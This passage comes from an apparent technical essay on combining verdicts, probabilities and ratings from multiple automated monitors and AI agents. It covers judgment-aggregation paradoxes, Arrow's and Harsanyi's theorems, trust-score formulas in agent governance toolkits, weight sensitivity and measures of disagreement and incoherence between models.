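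Changing the weights breaks the tie, but the decision then depends on the weights. The nearest set approves the release if an overruled answer about authenticity counts for less than one about a condition, and the nearest sets reject the release if the authenticity answer counts for more. Even with equal weights, the method can contradict most of the monitors. Suppose three of seven monitors accept everything, two report only a changed configuration and two report only an invalid signature. Accepting the release overrules eight answers and each alternative overrules at least ten, so the method approves the release even though four of the seven monitors consider it inauthentic.

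The company could also give up completeness by accepting a claim only when a large majority supports it. List and Pettit report that with k questions, requiring the support of more than (k − 1)/k of the members prevents contradictions. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject any one accepted claim, so at least one member must accept them all. If that member is consistent, the accepted claims are too. The example has three questions, so the company would need more than two thirds of the monitors to agree, which means all three. They are not unanimous on any question, so the company would reach no verdicts and could pass the case to a person.

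Majorities can't conflict in this way if the number of monitors is odd and they can be put in an order where, for every claim, those that accept it are all on one side of those that reject it. The majority verdicts then match those of the middle monitor, which are consistent. Monitors that read the same evidence and differ only in strictness would fit this pattern. But a company gains more from three monitors that look for different faults, and these are the most likely to produce the dilemma.

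The problem disappears if the company combines probabilities before turning them into verdicts. If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, the averages in the example are 2/3 for the signature, 2/3 for the configuration and 1/3 for authenticity. These averages are coherent, because two events that each have a probability of 2/3 can have a 1/3 probability of both happening. The contradiction appears only when the company rounds each average to a yes or no.

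Dietrich and List also describe a probabilistic version of voting on the conditions. The company pools the probability of each condition, then calculates the probability that both hold from an estimate of how the conditions are related. If the company treats them as independent, authenticity has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or about 0.44. Both 0.33 and 0.44 are far below a threshold of 0.8, so the company would halt with either method. In their companion paper, Dietrich and List prove that the same kinds of requirements that leave weighted averaging as the only way to pool probabilities lead to dictatorship for verdicts and rankings.

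### Rankings without a common scale

The result for rankings is Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It applies to finite groups of at least two members ranking at least three options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four conditions that no aggregation rule can meet together if the group's result must also be an ordering, never a cycle, a requirement it calls Social Ordering. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle any coherent rankings members submit. Weak Pareto requires the group to prefer one option to another if every member does. Non-dictatorship rules out a member whose strict preferences always become the group's. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the group's ranking of any two options to depend only on how the members rank those two.

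Points systems break the independence condition. Suppose five subsystems rank three actions, and each gives 2 points to its top choice, 1 to the next and 0 to the last. Three subsystems rank them release, patch, hold, and the other two rank them patch, hold, release. Patch wins by 7 points to 6. If those two subsystems move hold to the bottom of their lists, release wins by 8 points to 7, although every subsystem still ranks release and patch in the same order.

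Arrow's theorem applies to rules that receive only rankings. A company that asks for ratings from 0 to 10 has more information, and can rank options by their total ratings. This rule compares any two options using only their own ratings, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. However, adding the ratings treats a point as meaning the same thing on every subsystem's scale.

The winner can depend on this assumption. Suppose the tester gives version A 8 points and version B 5, while the security monitor gives A 4 and B 6. A wins by 12 to 11. If the security monitor had used a scale from 0 to 20 and doubled its ratings, B would have won by 17 to 16, even though the monitor's preferences and their relative strengths would have been the same. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that such ratings don't avoid Arrow's conclusion unless they can be compared between members.

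Giving every subsystem the same range doesn't justify the comparison. If the company rescales each subsystem's ratings so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, A and B tie at 1 point each. Adding version C, which the tester rates 0 and the security monitor rates 4, changes the tester's rescaled ratings to 1 for A and about 0.63 for B. The security monitor's rescaled ratings stay at 0 for A and 1 for B. B now wins by 1.63 to 1 because of a version that neither subsystem would choose.

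There is a stronger case for comparing calibrated probabilities across subsystems than ratings, because calibrated probabilities match observed frequencies. A rating of 8 can be comparable too if every subsystem estimates the same quantity, such as expected minutes of downtime. When ratings express different goals, no record of past releases can show how many points of one are worth a point of another.

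The company can sometimes do without ratings by restricting the options. Suppose it is choosing whether to release a version to 1%, 10% or 100% of users, and each subsystem ranks other sizes lower the further they are from its top choice in either direction. With an odd number of subsystems, majority votes between pairs of sizes produce a consistent ranking, with the median top choice first. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the rule no longer has to handle every possible ranking.

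### Harsanyi's case for a weighted sum

The best support for adding up different goals is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose a group and all its members rank gambles by expected utility, using the same probabilities. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. Then the group's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant.

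Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives a version of the theorem that also constrains the weights. None of them is negative if the group considers one gamble at least as good as another whenever every member does. They are all positive if the group also strictly prefers one gamble to another whenever some member does and no member has the opposite preference.

In the earlier clinic example, suppose one timetable is worth 10 to the intake agent and 0 to the provider agent, and another is worth 0 to the intake agent and 10 to the provider agent. A fair coin toss between them has an expected value of 5 for both agents. If a third timetable is worth 5 to both, they are indifferent between it and the toss, so the clinic must be too. Since the clinic also uses expected utility, it must value the third timetable exactly halfway between the other two. Applying the same reasoning to every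 mixture gives the theorem's result that the clinic's value must be a weighted sum of the agents' values.

A score equal to the lowest rating fails this test. It gives the third timetable 5 and the other two 0, so the coin toss has an expected score of 0 and the clinic strictly prefers the third timetable to the toss. Someone who thinks the clinic should never neglect one group completely may see this as a reason to reject Harsanyi's conditions. The strongest reply is that both agents accept the toss, so it is hard to say whom the clinic protects by refusing it.

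Harsanyi's theorem implies that a designer should use a weighted sum, but it doesn't determine the weights, so the system's owner still has to make the trade-offs. If the provider agent multiplies all its utilities by ten, dividing its weight by ten leaves the clinic's ranking unchanged. A weight therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the utility scales, and the problem of comparing those scales remains.

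The condition of shared probabilities is harder to meet when subsystems judge the facts for themselves. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, point out that people often share goals such as peace and prosperity but disagree about how to achieve them. The company could handle that disagreement by pooling the probabilities and keeping the shared goals. It has a more serious problem when the goals differ too.

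### When beliefs and values both differ

Suppose two agents are deciding whether to restart a server whose memory may be corrupted. Agent 1 keeps the service running, so it prefers a restart only if the memory is corrupted. Agent 2 investigates faults. A restart would destroy useful evidence if the memory is corrupted but would be an informative test if it is intact. Restarting subtracts 0.1 from each agent's utility, and doing nothing has a utility of 0.

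| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the memory is corrupted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Value of a restart if it is corrupted | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Value of a restart if it is intact | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Expected value after the cost | +0.7 | +0.7 | −0.1 |

The last figure uses the averaged probabilities and values from the rows above. Agent 1's expected value for the restart is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7, and reversing the roles gives 0.7 for Agent 2. With the averages, the restart has no expected benefit and a penalty of 0.1, so using them in a global score leads to rejecting an action that both agents prefer.

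Changing the weights can fix this case but not the general problem. If Agent 1 gets three quarters of the weight on both probabilities and values, the restart scores +0.1. But if the cost rises to 0.3, both agents still expect +0.5, while the score falls to −0.1.

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the group's probabilities depend only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values. They also require the group to adopt any probabilities that all members share, and never to choose an action when every member prefers another. Only a dictatorial rule for probabilities, under which the group always copies one particular member's, meets these requirements.

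Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the group combines beliefs and values separately. He assumes only that the group, like its members, ranks actions by expected utility and follows unanimous preferences. If the members differ enough, weak forms of the unanimity condition make one member a dictator, and no rule satisfies the strongest form. According to a corollary in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, if two agents have different probabilities and neither's utilities are just a rescaling of the other's, a group that follows their every unanimous strict preference has to adopt one agent's probabilities and utilities entirely.

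The company could avoid dictatorship by averaging the agents' expected values instead of their beliefs and values. Both agents report +0.7, so the average is +0.7 and the company restarts the server. This method always respects unanimity, but the company no longer has definite probabilities of its own. In the example, each state of the memory contributes 0.4 to the total before the cost. The two states could each have a probability of 0.5 and a value of 0.8, or they could have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and values of 0.5 and 2, respectively. Mongin shows that the paradox disappears if an outcome's value can vary freely with the state, but he doesn't consider this a real solution because it leaves so little of the original theory of beliefs.

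Averaging expected values also produces predictable regret. If the memory is corrupted, Agent 1 gains 0.9 and Agent 2 loses 1.1. If it is intact, the gains and losses are reversed. The average result is −0.1 in both cases, so a company that values the two goals equally can know in advance that the restart will be a mistake by its own standards. It was therefore correct to reject the restart based on the averaged beliefs and values.

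### Agreement for conflicting reasons

The two agents agree about the restart only because their disagreement about the facts cancels their disagreement about values. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015). In his example, everyone in a small traditional country wants a bridge to its modern neighbour. One group wants the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, a change they welcome. The other group loves the old way of life and expects it to survive the bridge. Mongin argues that an organization that wants to fund the bridge shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build it, because the two groups support it for opposing reasons.

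His argument applies more strongly to software. A group of people might claim a right to make a decision together even when their reasons conflict, but monitoring programs have no such claim. The programs' agreement matters as evidence about the facts, or because they represent people whose goals the company cares about. If Agent 2's forecast is wrong, the investigators it works for don't benefit from a restart just because Agent 2 voted for one.

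Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, backing out at 0 and dying at −5, so he wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths. Both can think so, but they can't both be right. The paper argues only that their agreement is no reason for society to favour the duel, not that society should forbid it.

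They solve this by requiring the group to follow unanimity only for choices between lotteries, their term for actions whose possible outcomes have probabilities that every member agrees on. They prove that a group meets this condition if and only if its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities, with weights that sum to 1, and its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The proof assumes that events can be divided as finely as necessary, and some weights may be negative unless the group meets further conditions. The restart isn't a lottery, because the agents disagree about the memory, so the system can use the averaged score to reject it without breaking the rule.

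The result is surprising because a condition about cases where members agree on the probabilities determines what the group should believe when they disagree. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a related 2016 theorem, by Danan and others, for subsystems that report ranges of probabilities. They require the group to follow unanimity when members agree about the value of the relevant outcomes, even if their beliefs differ. The group's values must again be a sum of the members' values, and its set of probabilities must lie within the averages of probabilities the members consider possible. If one subsystem allows 0.8 to 0.95 and another allows 0.1 to 0.3, the group can't use a figure outside 0.1 to 0.95.

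The restricted condition excludes some agreements that seem reasonable. Suppose two agents both value a restart at +1 if the memory is corrupted and −1 if it is intact, but one puts the probability of corruption at 0.9 and the other at 0.6. Any probability above 0.55 justifies the restart once its cost of 0.1 is subtracted, so both agents favour it for compatible reasons. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that this pair passes, in which unanimity counts if a single set of beliefs, which nobody has to hold, would justify the choice for every member.

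The original pair fails the test. The restart is worthwhile for Agent 1 only if the probability of corruption is above 0.55, and for Agent 2 only if it is below 0.45, so no shared probability makes it worthwhile for both. The duellists fail for the same reason. A designer can run this test automatically before accepting a unanimous recommendation, if the agents report their values as well as their preferred action.

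### Agreement that hides separate evidence

Subsystems that share values and assign identical probabilities can still reach a false conclusion if they have different evidence. This example adapts one of Mongin's, in which two people draw balls from an urn. Suppose two servers should run the same version, and each independently has a 5% chance of having upgraded itself overnight. Two monitors check one server each, and both find an upgrade. Each monitor reports a 0.05 probability that the servers match, because the other server probably hasn't upgraded, but the servers do match because both upgraded.

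A company that knows how the monitors work should be certain that the servers match. Each monitor reports 0.05 only when it has seen an upgrade, so two such reports mean that both servers have upgraded. But linear and geometric pooling both return 0.05, and multiplicative pooling with an even prior returns a lower figure. The company gets the right answer if it treats the reports as data, or if it lets the monitors read each other's reports and update before it combines them.

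*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) calls this problem "complementary ignorance" and raises it as an objection to the restricted condition of Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. If both monitors want to reinstall the old version because they think the servers probably don't match, they agree about the probabilities and the values, so the condition requires the company to agree with them. But the company can work out from the reports that the reinstallation is unnecessary. The condition is therefore more convincing when the subsystems have already shared their evidence.

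These examples also show the limits of asking each agent only how strongly it supports an action. Suppose two agents both think the memory is corrupted with probability 0.9, and both value a restart at +1 if it is and −1 if it isn't. Each reports support of +0.7, like the agents in the original pair. Averaging beliefs and values gives +0.7 for the new pair, which should restart the server, and −0.1 for the original pair, which shouldn't. No score computed from the two reports of support can distinguish these cases, so the company has to collect each agent's probabilities and values separately.

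## Combining different qualities into one index

An AI agent may be cheap to run but handle data insecurely, or be secure but wasteful. To give each agent a single score, a company has to combine its ratings for different qualities into a composite index. When the company chooses the formula, it also decides, often without noticing, how much efficiency makes up for poor security.

### Building the index

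The OECD handbook describes ten steps for building an index. For a company that governs agents, the main ones are choosing the qualities, putting them on one scale, and weighting and combining them. The handbook is about comparing countries, so the company also has to set the cut-offs for when an agent gains or loses permissions.

The OECD advises index developers to begin with what they want to measure, not with the data they already have. It also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. Research spending, for example, doesn't belong in an index of how well a country innovates, unless the index measures output per unit of spending. By the same reasoning, an agent's security rating shouldn't rise just because the agent has run more security scans.

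The qualities then need a common scale. Min-max scaling gives the worst agent 0 and the best 1000, and places the others proportionally between them. If the agents cost between €1.00 and €1.10 per task, a ten-cent difference becomes 1000 points. One extremely expensive agent would have the opposite effect, pushing all the others close together near the top. Rating each agent against a fixed target avoids both problems, but someone has to choose the target. As with the rescaled ratings of versions A and B, a shared range doesn't make a point of security worth the same as a point of efficiency.

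A company can set the weights by giving each of its experts 100 points to divide among the qualities and then averaging the results. The OECD finds that this works for at most ten to twelve indicators. Equal weights are also a choice, and they can be misleading. If a company gives equal weight to three efficiency indicators and one security indicator, efficiency counts three times as much as security.

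An index may count the same thing twice if two of its indicators are correlated, but correlation alone doesn't prove it. In 2003, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. The OECD uses this pair to ask whether such indicators should get less weight or whether they measure different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

### Weights as exchange rates

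Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, includes AgentMesh, which gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1000 but doesn't score the multi-agent system as a whole. Microsoft's draft specification *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025) sets default weights for five qualities. The last column below shows the weighted sum for an agent that scores 0 on one quality and 1000 on the other four.

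| Quality | Weight | Score with 0 on this quality |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | 0.25 | 750 |
| Resource efficiency | 0.15 | 850 |
| Output quality | 0.20 | 800 |
| Security posture | 0.25 | 750 |
| Collaboration health | 0.15 | 850 |

By default, an agent needs a score of 700 before another agent will trust it. An agent with a zero for security and full marks elsewhere scores 750, so it passes and lands in the "trusted" tier, which runs from 700 to 899. A zero for any one quality can't fail an otherwise perfect agent, because no quality has a weight above 0.30. An agent with zeros for both efficiency and collaboration and full marks elsewhere scores exactly 700 and also passes.

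The OECD points out that the weights in a weighted sum are rates of exchange, though people tend to read a weight of 0.25 as a measure of security's importance. With these weights, an agent can make up for losing 3 points of security by gaining 5 points of efficiency. Someone can believe that security matters more than efficiency without accepting that trade.

Giving security a higher weight doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the company wants to reject every agent with a security rating below 500, even those with full marks for everything else. With a pass mark of 700, security would need a weight of at least 0.6. But an agent with full marks for security and 250 for everything else would then score at least 700 and pass.

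The OECD recommends methods without compensation if weights are supposed to measure importance. A simple version would add up the weights of the qualities on which an agent scores at least 700. Scoring far above 700 on one quality would no longer make up for a low score on another. But an agent could still pass despite failing on one quality. The agent with no security would reach 700 on qualities worth 0.75 of the total weight, so it would pass if the company required 0.70.

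### Geometric means, minimums and floors

A geometric mean multiplies ratings instead of adding them, just as geometric pooling multiplies probabilities, so a high rating makes up less for low ones than it would in a weighted sum. In the OECD's example, one country has ratings of 21, 1, 1 and 1, and another has four ratings of 6. With equal weights, both have an ordinary average of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

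The geometric mean also changes which improvements are worth making. If the first country raises one of its 1s to 2, its geometric mean rises by 19%. If the second raises a 6 to 7, its mean rises by only 4%. An equally weighted sum would rise by the same number of points for both countries.

The next table applies four rules to four agents, with Microsoft's weights and a threshold of 700. The last column uses the weighted sum but also requires a security score of at least 600.

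| Agent | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Minimum | Sum with security floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security 0, the rest 1000 | 750, pass | 0, fail | 0, fail | Fail |
| Security 300, the rest 1000 | 825, pass | 740, pass | 300, fail | Fail |
| Efficiency 300, the rest 1000 | 895, pass | 835, pass | 300, fail | Pass |
| All five at 720 | 720, pass | 720, pass | 720, pass | Pass |

The geometric mean rejects the agent with no security but not the one with a security rating of 300, because an agent with full marks elsewhere needs a security rating of only about 240 to pass. The minimum rejects both, but it also rejects an agent whose only fault is using too many resources. Only the floor rejects both insecure agents and accepts the wasteful one.

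Kayenta's critical measurements are floors of this kind. Capping a score at the lowest critical rating also sets a floor, because an agent then passes only if every critical rating reaches the threshold.

If the floor for security is 600, an agent rated 599 fails and one rated 601 passes, although the difference may be measurement error. Each additional floor also increases the chance of rejecting a good agent. If each of five floors wrongly fails 2% of good agents, and the mistakes are unrelated, the company rejects almost 10% of its good agents. It should therefore set floors only for the few qualities where a failure does serious harm, and measure those qualities especially well.

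### Safeguards outside the sum

In AgentMesh, even an agent with a score of 750 must prove its identity with a cryptographic key, and it needs specific permission to use some tools. In an example from the specification, an agent with a score of 800 can't run a database query because it has permission only to read data.

A separate monitor quarantines an agent that makes more than 100 calls in a minute, fails 20 times in a row or has 10 requests refused for lack of permission. Quarantine blocks all the agent's activity in the system for 15 minutes, whatever its score. These safeguards make the weighted sum less dangerous than it would be alone. But they respond to visible misconduct, so they could miss an agent that has a serious vulnerability but behaves normally.

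Owners can also write policy rules. Microsoft's tutorial *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring* includes an example rule that stops agents with scores below 700 from writing data. A rule with higher priority lets "verified partners", which have scores of at least 900, do anything. Both rules depend on the weighted sum, and an agent with full marks on everything else can reach 900 with a security rating of 600. But rules can test any information the owner supplies, so an owner could write one that tests the security rating directly.

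The ratings also change slowly. According to the tutorial, each quality's rating is a moving average in which a new event counts for 10% and the previous rating for 90%. If an agent with full marks crosses its security boundary seven times in a row, its security rating falls to about 478, but its total is still about 870. Even if each breach also counted fully against policy compliance, the total would drop below 700 only after nine in a row.

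Averaging over time is another form of compensation, because good conduct makes up for earlier bad conduct. This makes sense for output quality, where one poor answer may be bad luck, but less sense for security, where a single breach can expose all the company's data.

The qualities are also not fully separate. A completed task raises the ratings for both output quality and policy compliance, while a failed task lowers only output quality. Microsoft reasons, fairly, that an agent can fail a task while following every policy. But an agent can also complete a task while breaking one, so completed tasks are weak evidence of compliance.

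### Two formulas for one score

A company that uses the toolkit also has to find out which formula it is running. Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide*, as of June 2026, describes the trust score as a weighted sum of four parts: 0.35 for policy compliance, 0.25 for task success, 0.25 for normal behaviour and 0.15 for identity. Security posture, efficiency and collaboration have no separate weights.

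With this formula, an agent that scores 0 for behaviour and 1000 for everything else again has a total of 750. An agent that scores 0 for compliance and 1000 for everything else has 650 and fails, because compliance has a weight of 0.35, above the 0.30 needed for one quality to fail an agent by itself. The guide's example report has ratings of 900 for compliance, 700 for task success, 650 for behaviour and 800 for identity. The formula gives a total of 772.5, but the report shows 750.

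An agent with a score of 450 is also "standard" in the tutorial but "probationary" in the specification and the guide. Quarantine ends automatically in the specification, but in the guide a person must reinstate the agent at a score of 300.

Microsoft's guide suggests trust score thresholds for deploying software based on risk tolerance: 800 for regulated industries, 700 for most companies and 500 for internal experiments. It has no data on how often agents with these scores cause harm. Like Kayenta's score, the trust score isn't a probability, so a company would have to compare past scores with its own record of incidents before choosing a threshold.

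### When compensation is right

Refusing all trade-offs can do as much harm as allowing too many. Suppose one agent costs €4 per task and its work needs €10 of corrections, while another costs €7 and needs €5 of corrections. The second agent is €2 cheaper overall, but a company that excluded any agent costing more than €6 per task would have to use the first.

Running costs and the cost of corrections can be added one for one, because a euro of either is worth the same to the company. Gross domestic product similarly weights goods and services by their relative prices. The OECD accepts that a high score on one purely economic indicator can offset a low score on another, but questions whether economic growth can make up for environmental damage or a loss of social cohesion.

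A weighted sum also requires the exchange rate between two qualities to stay the same whatever the other ratings are. The OECD calls this preference independence and gives a counterexample from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Agents can also fail this condition, since better output is worth much less from an agent that an attacker controls than from a secure one.

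A floor on security can make the condition more realistic. Once every remaining agent is reasonably secure, an improvement in output is worth about the same for all of them, and the company can safely trade output against cost. Above the floor, companies may also want to trade some security for other qualities, since few want perfect security at any cost.

### What to do about missing reports

So far, every agent has had a rating for every quality. The *HCS-25 AI Trust Score*, a draft method from Hashgraph Online (HOL), allows for missing ratings. It combines up to seventeen sources, such as uptime checks, marketplace feedback and test results, into a score from 0 to 100. It multiplies each rating by its weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight of the sources that contributed.

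Suppose two sources each give an agent 90, and a third source with double weight gives it 20. The score is (90 + 90 + 2 × 20) / 4 = 55. If the third source is missing and is left out of the average, the score is (90 + 90) / 2 = 90. Losing the worst report raises the score by 35 points, even though the agent hasn't improved.

Dividing by the remaining weight is the same as assuming that the missing source would have matched the average of the others. This may be reasonable if a source is missing because it doesn't apply to the agent. HOL uses the rule partly for this reason, since some sources cover only one marketplace and others count only when they have data. But if a security test timed out, the company has no grounds for assuming a score of 90.

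The OECD explains that most methods for filling gaps in data assume that whether a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. People with high incomes, for instance, may be less likely to report them, which would make the average reported income too low. No statistical test can detect this from the available data alone. The same problem arises when an agent's owner can choose which tests to publish.

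The company has several alternatives for the missing third report:

| Treatment | Score |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 90 |
| Count it as 0 | 45 |
| Use a typical rating, such as 60 | 75 |
| Allow any rating from 0 to 100 | 45 to 95 |

If the threshold is 70, the agent passes under the first and third treatments and fails under the second. The range shows that the decision depends on the missing report. The company can request the report or refer the case to a person. If the missing source has a floor, the agent shouldn't pass until the report arrives.

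HOL labels each rating as current, missing, timed out, faulty or stale, and reduces the influence of stale data. The full record therefore shows any gaps, but a system that reads only the total can't distinguish a 90 based on two sources from a 90 based on seventeen.

HOL's example also has the grouping problem described earlier. Giving the two ratings for output verification, quality and coverage, a weight of 1 each produces the example's total of 87.4. Output verification then counts twice as much as uptime, although both have a listed weight of 1.

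### Publishing the parts with the total

Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, proposes that an organization scoring an agent from 0 to 1 should also publish its ratings for separate qualities, such as identity, past behaviour and compliance. A company that receives the score can then apply its own weights or minimum scores to those qualities. The document is one person's draft for discussion, not an adopted standard, and it expires on 30 December 2026.

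The format leaves out a quality that the issuer never measures, and shows "null" for one that it measures but has no value for. In Hood's example, four qualities have ratings of 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.85, and reputation among other agents is null. The total is 0.78. A plain average of the four ratings would be 0.825, and counting the null as 0 would give 0.66, so the issuer must have used some other formula.

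Hood deliberately leaves the formula to each issuer and compares the issuers to credit bureaus, which keep their methods secret and may score the same person differently. This allows competition but makes fixed thresholds hard to use. A company that requires a score of 0.75 may accept an agent based on one issuer's score and reject the same agent based on another's. The draft encourages issuers to publish their methods but doesn't require it. By default, the total takes precedence over the parts in decisions.

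Hood also advises issuers against a plain weighted average, because it lets a high rating for one quality make up for a low rating for another. A low rating for identity or for technical proof of how the agent ran should dominate the total even when the other ratings are high. The draft also gives each agent a tier, separate from the score, for how well its identity has been verified, and a good record can't raise that tier. An agent can therefore have a trust score of 0.85 and still lack the verified identity it needs for financial transactions.

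### Testing the weights

Since nobody can prove that a set of weights is correct, a company should test how much its decisions depend on the weights it uses. For example, an agent might be rated 900 for compliance, 400 for efficiency, 800 for output quality, 500 for security and 900 for collaboration. With Microsoft's weights, it scores 705 and passes. If the company moves 0.05 of the weight from output quality to security, the score falls to 690 and the agent fails.

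A short calculation shows which agents need this test. Moving weight d from one quality to another changes the score by d times the difference between their ratings. This agent's ratings differ by at most 500, so moving 0.05 changes its score by at most 25 points. Any agent with the same spread and a score above 725 would still pass after any such move. An agent whose ratings are all at least 700 passes under every set of weights.

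Disputes about weights therefore matter only for agents with uneven ratings. The company can settle many of these cases by scoring each agent with the most and least favourable weights, within limits everyone accepts. An agent that fails with the most favourable weights would fail with any accepted weights, and the company can trust one that passes with the least favourable weights without resolving the dispute. It should investigate the agents whose result depends on the weights. The OECD describes a related method, called "benefit of the doubt", in which each country gets the weights that give it the highest score.

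The choice of weights can change a ranking considerably. The handbook's main example is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight indicators, including patents, internet use and years of schooling. The OECD ranked 23 countries using five ways of setting the weights. Finland came first every time, but Norway ranged from fifth to sixteenth.

In a broader test, the OECD recalculated the rankings many times with randomly chosen scales, weights and combining rules, sometimes leaving out an indicator. The combining rule had the largest effect. With equal weights, Finland ranked first under a weighted sum, second under a geometric mean and third under a method based on pairwise comparisons. The OECD concluded that the index would not be a robust measure if this range of methods reflected real disagreement among experts.

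A company can recalculate the scores of all its agents with different weights and see how many agents cross the threshold. It should count these changed decisions instead of changed ranks, because a move from tenth to fifteenth place makes no difference if both places come with the same permissions.

Testing only the weights can also give false reassurance. If the company varies the weight on security from 0.20 to 0.30, the agent with a security score of 0 and full marks elsewhere scores between 700 and 800, so it passes every time. The company discovers the problem only if it also varies the combining rule, because the agent's geometric mean is 0 under all of these weights.

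## Measuring and locating the disagreement

A company can measure how far apart the reports are and keep the result next to the global score.

### How much of the uncertainty is disagreement

Count a safe version as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. If the probability of safety is p, the variance of this outcome (its average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). The variance is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. For reports p₁ to pₙ with an average of m,

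m(1 − m) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + average of (pᵢ − m)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty within each subsystem's report, and the second is the spread between the reports.

| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Uncertainty within reports | 0.08625 | 0.1875 |
| Spread between reports | 0.10125 | 0 |
| Share due to disagreement | 54% | 0% |

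Both profiles average 0.75 and so have the same total, but more than half of Profile A's total comes from disagreement. The squared distances from the average are 0.04 for the tester, 0.04 for the planner, 0.0225 for the data checker and 0.3025 for the security monitor. The security monitor therefore accounts for about 75% of the spread. Unlike K, the conflict term in Dempster's rule, the spread is always 0 when the reports are identical.

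The same split works with entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for even odds. A probability of 0.75 has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The four reports in Profile A have an average entropy of 0.44 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.37, or 46% of the total. Variance gave 54%, so a company that sets a limit on this share has to stick to one measure.

An alarm for disagreement must also account for how much disagreement is normal. The two calibrated subsystems from earlier have separate tests that are each right 80% of the time. For 32% of versions, one reports 0.8 and the other 0.2. Disagreement then makes up 36% of the variance, so an alarm set at 30% would go off for almost a third of all versions, even though both subsystems work as designed.

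### Answers that can't all be right

Measuring the spread requires at least two reports on the same question. Many systems of AI agents produce only one, because a planner saves money by sending each question to a single specialist. Answers to different questions can still contradict one another. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election, and two agents each give a different candidate a 0.6 probability of winning. Either answer is reasonable by itself, but the probabilities add up to 1.2 when they should add up to 1.

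*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) measures such contradictions with the compositional residual, which is the distance from the assembled probabilities to the nearest coherent set. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each probability. For example, the nearest coherent pair to 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.5 and 0.5, so the residual is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14.

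In a much worse case from the paper, four specialists helped forecast which sector would produce the largest stock-market debut by a US AI startup in 2026: infrastructure, model developers, applications or anything else. Each specialist saw only a yes-or-no question about its own sector. Their probabilities added to 2.50, which is 1.50 too much. Taking 0.375 off each gives the nearest coherent set, so the residual is √(4 × 0.375²) = 0.75. If the system bought bets at these prices, a bookmaker could sell it all four for 2.50 and pay out only 1, whichever sector won.

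The spread in Profile A is a special case of the same measure. All four reports concern one event, so they are coherent only if they are equal. The nearest coherent set has all four reports at 0.75, and the squared distance to it is 0.405, four times the spread of 0.10125.

Kotawala also proves when a designer can skip this check. Suppose each question goes to one component, and each component's own answers are coherent. The combined answers are certain to be coherent if and only if no connection between the components' questions rules out any combination of individually coherent answers. In the election example, each agent can coherently report any number from 0 to 1, but the pair is coherent only if the two numbers add up to 1. If one agent forecasts an election and another forecasts rain, and the two events are logically unconnected, every pair of probabilities is coherent.

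### How often agents contradict one another

The theorem shows that incoherent combinations exist but not how common they are. Kotawala tested how common they are with four small or mid-sized language models on 469 groups of connected questions. In some groups, one statement was the negation of another. In others, one statement joined two others with "and" or "or". In the rest, exactly one of several outcomes would happen.

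Kotawala first adjusted each model's answers to each group of questions to make them coherent, then randomly assigned each question in the group to one of the four models. Repeating this four times per group gave 1,876 combinations. Because each model's own answers were already coherent, any incoherence came from mixing them. The combined answers were incoherent in 94% of cases with several mutually exclusive outcomes, 66% with a negation, 43% with "or" and 33% with "and".

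Four runs of a single model still produced between 22% and 60% as much incoherence, so differences between models were only part of the cause. A stronger panel, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, answered only the questions with exclusive outcomes. Its average residual was 0.072, compared with 0.118 for the weaker panel, but its answers were still incoherent 97.8% of the time. That percentage counts every residual above zero, and only 43% of the residuals were above 0.05.

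Small residuals can also come from chance, because each model's probability is an average of eight samples. Kotawala therefore describes a test that adds up the evidence over many groups and limits the risk of a false alarm no matter when the operator stops. In a demonstration on single models' answers, with that risk set at 1 in 10,000, the test detected persistent incoherence in three of the four models, after 16, 177 and 422 groups.

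### What a contradiction costs

Kotawala estimated the cost of incoherence by comparing bets based on the original probabilities with bets based on the nearest coherent ones. For a bettor who divides a stake in proportion to the stated probabilities, the cost averaged 0.115 nats per bet over 1,770 bets. The nat is a logarithmic unit, and a gain of 0.115 nats means a payoff about 12% higher. The average counts 518 bets without a single winner as zero, and on the other 1,252 the cost was 0.168 nats. For bettors whose strategies correct incoherent probabilities, the cost on the same bets fell to 0.006 nats, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

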